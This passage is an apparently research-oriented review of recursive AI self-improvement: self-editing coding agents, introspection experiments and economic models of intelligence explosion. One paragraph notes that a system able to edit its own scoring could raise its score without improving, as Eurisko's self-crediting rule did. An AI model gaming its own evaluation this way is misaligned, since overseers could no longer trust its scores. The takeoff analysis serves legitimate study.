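Programming skill is useful for editing an agent, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself. Getting better at other work, such as writing poetry, is much less likely to help an agent rewrite its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on a fixed procedure for suggesting changes, and people designed that procedure for coding tasks.

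*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made that procedure editable. A *hyperagent* is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including the meta agent's own instructions and code. In the first version, which is very simple, the task agent makes one call to a language model. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and can modify anything in the code.

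This freedom brought no clear benefit on Polyglot. The median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, slightly less than the original system's rise to 38.0%. The differences appeared when the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it, and when it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking, and in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

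| System, median of five runs | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than every other search except the one that people had adapted by hand. Its lead over that search could be due to chance, so self-editing seems to have replaced the human adaptation without clearly surpassing it.

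The first agent's zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress, because it failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Judging by the program's notes, conferences had accepted about half of the papers in its validation set, so guessing would score about 0.5 once the format was right. The more meaningful comparison is with an existing reviewing agent built by people, which scored 0.630.

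Zhang and colleagues also tested the meta agent separately from the task agents it had produced. They took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They now kept the meta agent fixed while it made up to 50 new task agents, and measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one.

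| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, and it carried over to a kind of work that the meta agent had never seen. This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that an improver got better at making improvements. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 in the same kind of test, so what they had learned about editing did not transfer.

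The evolved meta agents had acquired some generally useful features. One agent had written code to record the score of every generation and calculate whether results were improving. Another feature was a lasting memory for explanations and plans. According to one entry, generation 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next change should combine the two. According to a later entry, a correction had gone too far and led the agent to accept 94% of papers.

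The size of the gain should be interpreted cautiously because the first grading agent also scored zero for failing to use the required format. A meta agent that reliably fixed the format could gain a great deal from that alone. The evolved meta agents could do something the original one rarely managed in 50 attempts, but some of what they did may have been quite basic.

A longer experiment gave much weaker evidence that the gains build on one another. With 200 iterations and free self-editing, the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 on the grading task, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have provided a head start that most of the runs without it later made up.

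Another experiment combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader built by people, which avoids the problem of the zero score. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. But there was no run in which the original meta agent improved the same grader, so it is unclear how much the better improver contributed.

In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change the language models, the tasks, the choice of parents or the scoring. Zhang and colleagues have also tried letting the system alter how it chooses parents, but they call the results preliminary and do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They prevented the system from changing the scoring partly for safety and partly to keep the experiments stable. If a system can edit its own scoring, raising its score may be easier than improving, as Eurisko's self-crediting rule illustrates.

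## Whether understanding its own design helps a system improve faster

All the agents in the previous section could read their own code, and some got better at improving it. Ren and colleagues describe self-improvement as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own way of working. A system can do all of this by trial and error, without understanding why any of its changes help.

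"Self-understanding" can mean three different abilities. The first is *code access*. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, could read the code of the tool they used to open files. The second is a *causal account* of the design. An agent with this ability would know why showing selected lines of a file works better than showing the whole file, well enough to predict when it would make no difference. The third is *introspection*. An agent would have this if its language model could report what was happening inside its own network when it chose the wrong file.

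An outside engineer with a copy of the files has the same access to the code as the system does, and can have the same causal account of how it works. Introspection is the only thing that might give the system knowledge that an equally able outsider lacks, and even then the outsider can examine the system closely, because researchers can record and alter every number inside a neural network.

### Yudkowsky's case for seed AI

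Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) argues for designing a seed AI to understand itself. His argument starts from a weakness of evolution, which finds a thousand separate improvements more easily than two changes that are harmful alone but helpful together.

His example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter words, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many words are redundant. Giving one of them a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein. But it would also alter every existing protein whose gene contains that word, and nearly all complex organisms would die unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. The code therefore doesn't change through evolution. A programmer facing the same problem would replace the word everywhere with a synonym and then reassign it.

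Understanding a design can make the search for improvements much faster. A blind search might have to try all 75 million ways of changing five out of 100 yes/no choices, while a designer who knows which five depend on one another needs only one try.

Yudkowsky then describes what a mind might gain by working on itself. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter, because people can't perceive code the way they perceive shapes, whereas an AI could have a sense for it. People also can't observe how their memories form or how their attention shifts, but an AI's design could let it observe and adjust both.

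He divides the growth of this understanding into four stages. First, the system can make code run faster without changing what it does. Next, it learns what parts of the code are for, so it can swap one way of storing a list for another. Then it can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to particular algorithms, which lets it invent new ones. Finally, it can trace how its source code produces thinking and how thinking produces intelligence. He warns that even then, its inventions may not be better than its programmers'.

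The argument from coordinated changes convincingly supports design over blind mutation. It does not show that a system has an advantage over outside engineers, since Yudkowsky says humans routinely plan coordinated changes. A sense for code would help an AI edit any program, not only its own. Yudkowsky also treats a weak AI studying itself as one case of a weak AI studying a complicated system, and expects it to start with small parts for which programmers supply clear tests. Introspection is therefore the main advantage that depends on the system studying itself.

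The comparison with blind mutation has also become less relevant since 2002, because language models now routinely make several connected changes to a program, whether or not it is their own.

### Reasons to expect little from self-understanding

Yudkowsky imagined a mind assembled from parts that people had designed for a purpose. A trained network is much harder to understand, because its source code specifies the layers and the learning rule but almost nothing about what the network learned. The code for the small digit-reading network would fit on a page, but its 79,400 weights are unlabeled. One revision of the Seed AI entry on LessWrong also suggests that neural networks may have a much harder time improving themselves, though it gives no reason.

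A system might also improve itself effectively without studying its own design. A language model that has learned from the research literature can propose changes to transformers in general, and many of these changes will suit the model because it is a transformer.

Trial and error has a strong record too. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual development of architectures as an opaque process that relies on rules of thumb and individual experience. As Yudkowsky points out, evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding. But these successes don't show how much faster the same search would have gone with a good causal account.

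### Architectures designed from an analysis of recall

Poli and colleagues tried to replace some of the trial and error with an analysis of what a language model has to do. One requirement is recall. If a text contains the pairs A–3, F–7 and K–1, and then F appears again, the network should output 7. The pairs change from text to text, so the network can't learn the answer in advance. An attention layer can look back at the earlier F, but a network with a fixed-size memory must already have stored the pair.

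The researchers built six artificial tests, each for one skill. Three test recall, using simple pairs, pairs of varying length, and pairs with irrelevant symbols mixed in. The others test copying selected symbols in order, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed facts. Training a small network on a test takes minutes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave all the designs with fixed-size memories the same total amount of memory.

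Poli and colleagues tried 21 designs. Among networks with only one kind of layer, Mamba was best at compression, while Hyena, which is based on convolutions, was best at recalling pairs of varying length. Networks that alternated between kinds of layer were on average 8.1% more accurate across the tests. The researchers then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on ordinary text. With the same amount of computation, the new designs reached a perplexity up to 20% lower than strong versions of the transformer, Hyena and Mamba. The mixtures of Hyena and attention worked best when about a quarter of their layers were attention.

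The analysis can raise *p* in the speedup formula by suggesting which parts to combine, and lower *e* by providing a test that needs little compute. The test worked well for successive versions of Hyena, whose scores closely tracked their later perplexity on text, but it was less reliable for comparing different families of architecture. The memorisation test predicted nothing, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on it. Feeding the models single bytes instead of pieces of words changed the ranking of the architectures considerably.

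*Physics of Language Models* (2025) explains why artificial tests can reveal differences between designs that ordinary text does not. Ordinary text contains few clear examples of multi-step reasoning, and models trained on 100 billion tokens of it failed even the simplest two-step questions. On artificial tasks, one design may score 90% and another 5%. Chance still affects the scores, and smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on one task even with two runs and four learning rates. The paper therefore compares designs across several model sizes and three amounts of data.

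Analysis thus led to better networks than existing ones, with far fewer candidates than the 1,773 experiments of ASI-ARCH. This comparison doesn't measure a speedup, because the projects had different goals and neither *Physics of Language Models* nor Poli and colleagues ran an equally large search without the analysis. ASI-ARCH's best designs drew somewhat more on analyses of earlier experiments than its other designs did, but this is only a correlation. In both *Physics of Language Models* and the work of Poli and colleagues, the analysis also came from people studying networks from the outside.

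### Removing the evidence about failures

Several experiments of 2026 tested something close to a causal account by withholding the evidence an automated editor would need to form one. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent, Claude Code, design scaffolds for another model that classifies texts. They varied what the agent could see of earlier attempts:

| Information available to the agent | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
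|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold only, with independent proposals | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores of earlier scaffolds | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full records of each run | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Code and scores alone did not clearly improve on independent proposals. The full records of prompts, tool calls and answers raised the median by about 15 points. They let the agent work out why a scaffold had failed as well as how badly. The summaries did not help, so a poor account of a failure may be no more useful than no account.

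In a separate search on programming tasks, the agent's first two proposals each combined a code repair with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the original. Using ordinary causal reasoning, the agent guessed that the prompt change common to both was to blame and tested the repairs without it. It later turned to a safer addition, which became the best design of the run.

The comparison gave every method the same number of evaluations but did not equalize how much each method read. In the most demanding setting, one evaluation produced up to 10 million tokens of records, compared with at most 26,000 tokens of feedback in the rival methods that Lee and colleagues surveyed. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore required a higher *c*, the work of choosing each proposal.

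Other experiments also suggest that a score alone is poor guidance, but their results differ on what to add. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports that success on 50 research questions fell from 36% to 18% when the editor lost its records of individual functions and its guidance on where to edit. The same change also removed a limit on edit size, and each version ran only once. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) describes a system that speeds up programs for graphics chips. Over five trials, the average speedup was 2.52 times with the full system and 2.00 times when it did not manage earlier attempts. Withholding the detailed performance measurements reduced the speedup by less.

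*EMHO* (2026) describes a similar test with agents that navigate simulated surroundings. The best scaffold scored 63.3 when the editor had only the current code and score, 66.7 when it also had records of behaviour, and 70.0 when it had the history of edits instead of those records. In a set of 30 tasks, each 3.3-point gap would be a single task, so these differences may mean very little.

These experiments mostly concern causal knowledge in general. In *Meta-Harness* and *Grow the Harness*, the editor was an outside engineer working on a scaffold for a different model.

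*BOXBOX* (2026) comes closer to self-modification, with an agent that revises its own scaffold while it speeds up other programs. On 14 tasks, the agent made programs 1.58 times as fast when it could edit the whole scaffold and 1.35 times as fast when it could edit only preset parts. This comparison measures the value of being allowed to change the code, not of understanding it. Unrestricted editing did worse in *Grow the Harness*, where the editor had also lost its evidence about where the faults were. Freedom to edit may help mainly when the editor knows where the faults are, but no experiment here varied that freedom and that knowledge separately.

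### Comparing failures across tasks and lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine tests richer evidence in a system that does edit itself. Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changed what an agent sees before it rewrites its code. In the older system, it sees one failed task. The new one sometimes does the same, but it can also make two kinds of comparison:

- In *reaction-norm mutation*, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both.
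- In *cross-lineage hybridization*, it compares its attempt with that of an agent from another branch on the same task. It then adapts the useful behaviour to its own code instead of copying the other agent's files.

The program also favours test tasks that at least one agent has failed, so that different branches attempt the same tasks more often.

Suppose success on a task depends on ten parts of the agent, one of which is faulty. After one failure, choosing a part to repair at random gives a one in ten chance of picking the faulty one. If a second failed task shares three of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, choosing among the shared parts raises the chance to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the comparisons are sound. In their simulations, they assume how much more often an informed edit succeeds, so the results can't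 show that real agents benefit.

In the main experiment, each system had 200 tests and 24 self-edits, using the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| System | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine without cross-lineage comparison | not tested | 74.6% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine without cross-task comparison | not tested | 79.7% |
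| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |

The lead is only three tasks on SWE-bench but about nine on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot also improved on two benchmarks the search had not used, from 16.7% to 26.7% on one and from 41.7% to 55.0% on the other. The different kinds of edit used similar numbers of tokens, so longer prompts probably don't explain the gains.

Liu and colleagues conclude that both comparisons contribute, but their table is less clear. Removing either one brings the result back to about the level of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so neither helped noticeably by itself, although the theory predicts that each should. They may work only in combination, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

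This is the best evidence so far that a self-editing system makes better changes when it has better information for diagnosing its problems. But an outside engineer could read the same archive and make the same comparisons, so the result does not depend on the agent editing itself. The fixed-modifier experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tested whether a more skilled editor helps.

### How accurately language models report on themselves

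Researchers have mostly studied introspection by testing whether a language model's reports about itself are true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain the concept of capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's internal activity on a text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activity in a new conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable injection layer and strength.

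Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The influence must run inside the network, because a model might otherwise infer its state from reading its own earlier answers. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state, and not merely be biased towards a certain word. His experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), altering hidden states while keeping the visible text the same changed the models' reports, which supports the causal link between state and report.

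Noticing a planted concept is very different from knowing why a design works. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. A model may also correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned this in training, not because it examined itself.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model could predict the effects of interventions on itself, which is closer to the kind of question an engineer would ask. In one task, they replaced part of the model's internal activity on "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and asked how the answer would change. In another, they asked how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The interventions were on Qwen3-8B, and the predictions came from a copy of it and from Llama-3.1-8B, a different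 model of similar size.

| Explainer | Replaced activity, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, the model could hardly predict these effects. Most of the improvement came from training on data the researchers had collected from the outside, even for the other model. Being the same model added another 10 and 25 points.

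Part of this advantage seems to come from similarity between models rather than from being the same system. When the task was to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. A Llama model with 70 billion weights improved from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between its internal activity and that of Llama-3.1-8B. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites research that also attributes most of a same-model advantage to similarity between models.

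For a search, the more useful advantage of self-explanation may be that it needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance at explaining itself, depending on the measure. With the same share, Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final performance at explaining Llama, which was lower than Llama's. A system that explains itself could therefore produce a causal account from fewer training examples, even if an outsider could eventually write one nearly as good.

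Other tests give conflicting results. The usual method, explained in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), is to train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. If the first model has private knowledge, it should do better. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in an experiment reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* found none for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when each predicted how changes to a prompt would affect its answers. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones.

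Models also fail at apparently simple questions about themselves. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments of grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimated the randomness setting used for their own output no better than the setting used for other models' output. *Don't Ask* (2026) finds that asking a model for a numerical rating of an internal state changes that state. An engineer would do better to measure the setting or the state directly.

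None of these experiments tested whether introspection leads to better designs. A model might describe its internal activity accurately without knowing which change to its architecture would help.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give several copies of one self-editing system the same model, the same starting code, and the same total computation. All of them would see the code, the scores and the records of earlier runs. They would differ only in what else they received:

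| Additional information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| An accurate causal account of the design | Measures the value of understanding |
| An equally long account that links failures to the wrong parts | Checks that the content matters, not just the extra text |
| The model's own reports on its internal states | Measures the value of introspection |
| Another model's reports on the same states, from equal training data | Checks whether the source of the reports matters |

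The researchers would have to check the accurate account before the search began, by using it to predict the effects of removing or altering parts of the system. An automated editor in *VERSE* (2026) already keeps a similar account, a "harness-anatomy" note that matches each type of failure with the parts of the scaffold that can and cannot fix it. Comparing searches with and without such a note would be a good start.

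Detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about ten runs per condition if results varied as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did on Polyglot (a standard deviation of 2.3 points). The five conditions would cost about $1.1 million in total if each run cost $22,000, as that system's search on SWE-bench did.

The budget must include the computation used to produce the account. Suppose an account makes a search four times as fast but takes half as much computation to produce as the whole unaided search. The total is then three-quarters of the unaided computation, a speedup of only 1.33. Using the account for several searches would spread out the work of producing it, but each successful edit changes the design that the account describes. The experiment would therefore also have to measure how quickly an account goes out of date and how much work it takes to correct.

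## Whether self-improvement would speed up over time

A system that gets better at improving itself may still progress more and more slowly, because each round of improvement uses up some of the easiest changes. A new tool that lets researchers find improvements four times as fast gives a one-off speedup if nothing further follows from it. The gain compounds if the improved system builds a better tool, which leads to a better system, and so on, provided that each round adds more than the growing difficulty takes away. In the long test of hyperagents, runs with experience from earlier tasks started ahead, but most runs without it later caught up, which looks more like a one-off gain.

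### A growth model of research

Economists have a standard equation for how research drives the growth of a technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computation to train. *L* is research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to:

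**L^λ × A^(−β)**

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 1, the growth rate of *A* halves each time *A* doubles, so a fixed group of researchers needs twice as long for each doubling as for the one before.

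Now suppose AI does the research, and effort grows in proportion to *A* because more efficient algorithms let the same computers do more research. Replacing *L* with *A* turns the expression into A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times as large.

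| Research effort | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| Grows with *A*, λ = 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years |
| Grows with *A*, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| Grows with *A*, λ = 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

In the last row, the doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on. Infinitely many of them would take 7.7 years in total, so *A* would become infinite by then. That cannot happen, because training a network always takes some computation. At some point λ must fall or β must rise, which ends the acceleration.

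World population once seemed to follow a curve of this kind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes a 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

Fast progress alone does not show whether gains are compounding. Suppose λ = 0.7 and a tool quadruples the speed of research once. The first doubling then takes three months, and each of the first four is quicker than the corresponding doubling with λ = 1.2 and no tool. The fifth takes about seven months in both cases, and from the sixth onwards the doublings are quicker with λ = 1.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same distinction as a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress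 gets harder. Improvements compound when this number exceeds 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing the number.

### Delays and bottlenecks

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but some parts of research take the same time however much effort is available. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on training runs that nobody can shorten and 40% on planning, coding and analysis. If AI makes the second part *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

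**1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/s)**

With *s* = 10 the factor is 1.56, and with *s* = 100 it is 1.66. Even if the second part took no time, the factor would stay below 1.67. Thorstad gives a similar example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, so the whole can become at most ten times as fast.

This cap limits how many projects a team can finish in a year, but not how much each project achieves. A team that picks better experiments gets more out of each run, which corresponds to a higher *p* in the speedup formula for a single search. Better algorithms can also shorten training runs, though companies have so far tended to use such savings to train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The cap is therefore strict for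 one round of research but may loosen over several rounds.

A similar limit applies when AI can improve only some of the algorithms a system needs. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the computation. If AI reduces the computation for one of them to almost nothing but doesn't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A routine that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. In both cases, progress may accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little work, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where each test takes a lot of work.

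Some better algorithms may also need more computation before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used for training. If *T* stops growing, better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept building larger models. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed supply of computers could look for algorithms that suit those computers.

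Money could relieve some of these bottlenecks. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to build still more capable models. This loop could produce acceleration even if the loop through algorithms were too weak to do so alone. It would be slower than the algorithmic loop, because it depends on building chips, data centres and power supplies.

Finally, the acceleration might be limited to a narrow kind of work. An AI could keep getting better at improving training code without getting much better at work where success is harder to measure, such as managing a company. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow ever faster while the effect on the wider economy remained modest.

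### How large the returns might be

The economic model is recent, but the disagreement about its exponents is much older. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains the disagreement by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's activity depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Activity levelled off when *k* was below 1 and doubled every two minutes when *k* was 1.0006.

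The speed of this growth depended on a small share of delayed neutrons. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between fast and delayed feedback for AI. A system that improves by rewriting its software or renting more computers can reinvest its gains almost at once, while one that needs new chip factories must wait years.

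The number *k* and the exponents measure slightly different things. A reactor with *k* above 1 grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, whereas λ above β makes the doubling time itself shrink. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment is nearly worthless. If *w* units of thinking yield a gain of log(*w*), then 1,000 units yield 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units and starting again yields 6.915.
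- In an *intelligence combustion*, AI joins the world economy and growth continues roughly exponentially, at a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, one system reinvests large gains on a short timescale and soon leaves human abilities far behind.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. Brains grew only about fourfold over some five million years, while natural selection stayed about equally powerful, and he sees no sign that each further gain in intelligence took ten times as much selection as the last. He argues that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a mind that got better at improving itself should gain intelligence faster and faster.

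This is some evidence against the fizzle, but it comes from a single line of animals and is subject to the observation selection effect, because if returns had fallen sharply before the human level, nobody would be there to examine the fossils. The argument also holds only if difficulty would rise in a similar way for engineers, who start from different designs and may run out of easy improvements at a different point.

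#### Hanson on easy gains

Hanson had already questioned these expectations in an exchange on the Extropians mailing list, which Yudkowsky's *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) quotes and answers. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long series of easy, large improvements to its own architecture, and gave three reasons to doubt that it would. Smarter creatures can carry out any one improvement more easily, but they will already have tried the easiest ones. Growth happens across a whole economy rather than in a single creature alone. Large, easy gains are very rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements.

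Yudkowsky replied that humans improving their society are a poor comparison, because they don't control the process that designs their brains. He also read the history of AI differently, as a few great successes separated by long stretches of failure. From this he predicted that a seed AI would alternate between sudden leaps and bottlenecks. During a leap, each gain in intelligence would make the next one possible, and at a bottleneck, progress would stop until people added computing power or fixed the code. He admitted that he was guessing where the first bottleneck would come.

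The experiments described earlier support Hanson's argument about the social side of growth. About half of the components in ASI-ARCH's designs came from a library of human papers, and people built the language models and benchmarks that every self-editing system relied on. But Hanson's point about small improvements does not rule out acceleration. A thousand improvements of 1% each would multiply efficiency by about 21,000, so how fast they arrive matters more than their size.

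In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav uses a toy model to show how sudden leaps could arise. The program fills a space with scores, using a method designed for drawing mountain landscapes, and starts an AI at a random point. The AI's intelligence is the score at its current point multiplied by its resources. At each of 2,048 steps, its resources grow by 0.1%. The AI then moves to a neighbouring point if one scores higher, searches every point in the surrounding region and moves to the best one. A more intelligent AI can search a larger region.

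In nine of 14 runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, when the region became large enough to include a higher peak. One jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. Growth in resources alone would have made it less than eight times as intelligent over the whole run. These results depend heavily on how fast the region grows with intelligence, a choice niplav calls more or less arbitrary. niplav ran each setting only once, and the landscape contains far fewer useless designs than a real search space would. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the model very much.

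#### Hall on the bootstrap fallacy

Critics have called self-improving AI the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the name to decades of learning programs that stopped improving at a low level, with AM and Eurisko as the usual examples. The critics also argue on theoretical grounds that a program needs strong built-in assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and that those assumptions limit what it can learn. Chimpanzees, for example, can learn, but they will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

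Hall accepts that many systems have such a ceiling but denies that every system must. His best counterexample is the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and science as a whole has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can also build a community of such machines. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only with a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would begin more slowly than many people expected.

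Self-improvement could continue without limit and still slow down. In the growth model with λ = 0.7, *A* eventually exceeds any given level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Hall's argument therefore counters the claim that self-improvement must stop, without showing that it would speed up. Hall expected a slow start partly because he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but language models became useful programmers early on.

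#### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth for so long that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Besides bottlenecks, he points to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the energy a chip can use without overheating. His two other objections concern the exponents more directly.

The first is that good ideas become harder to find, which would be true for AI researchers too. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but this took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

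These examples show that β is greater than zero, but self-improvement accelerates only if β is less than λ. When a technology grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled about four times, so λ/β was roughly 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, chips would have improved faster and faster, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last.

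Thorstad also objects that research effort would not grow in that proportion. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

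Whether gains count as linear depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, a fixed difference between two players corresponds to fixed odds of winning, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same grow exponentially. But the objection is right that a forecast needs a measurement of how much research a more efficient system can do.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

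Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this from data. More efficient algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort makes algorithms more efficient. Progress accelerates without any growth in other inputs if this product is greater than 1:

**(λ ÷ β) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency)**

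The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The last factor is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency (2.7 is the base of natural logarithms, which makes the factors multiply correctly). Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are both estimated to have tripled every year, so the first factor, λ/β, is about 1. Each additional point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

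Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, and the whole product is 0.56. For the product to reach 1, research effort would have had to grow about twelvefold. If the product is 0.56, β = 1 and nothing else grows, each doubling of efficiency would take about 36% longer than the one before.

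This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table repeats the calculation for each, leaving everything else unchanged:

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point | Product, if AI made research four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 42% | 0.21 |
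| 2.5 times (first stage, largest models) | 18% | 0.47 |
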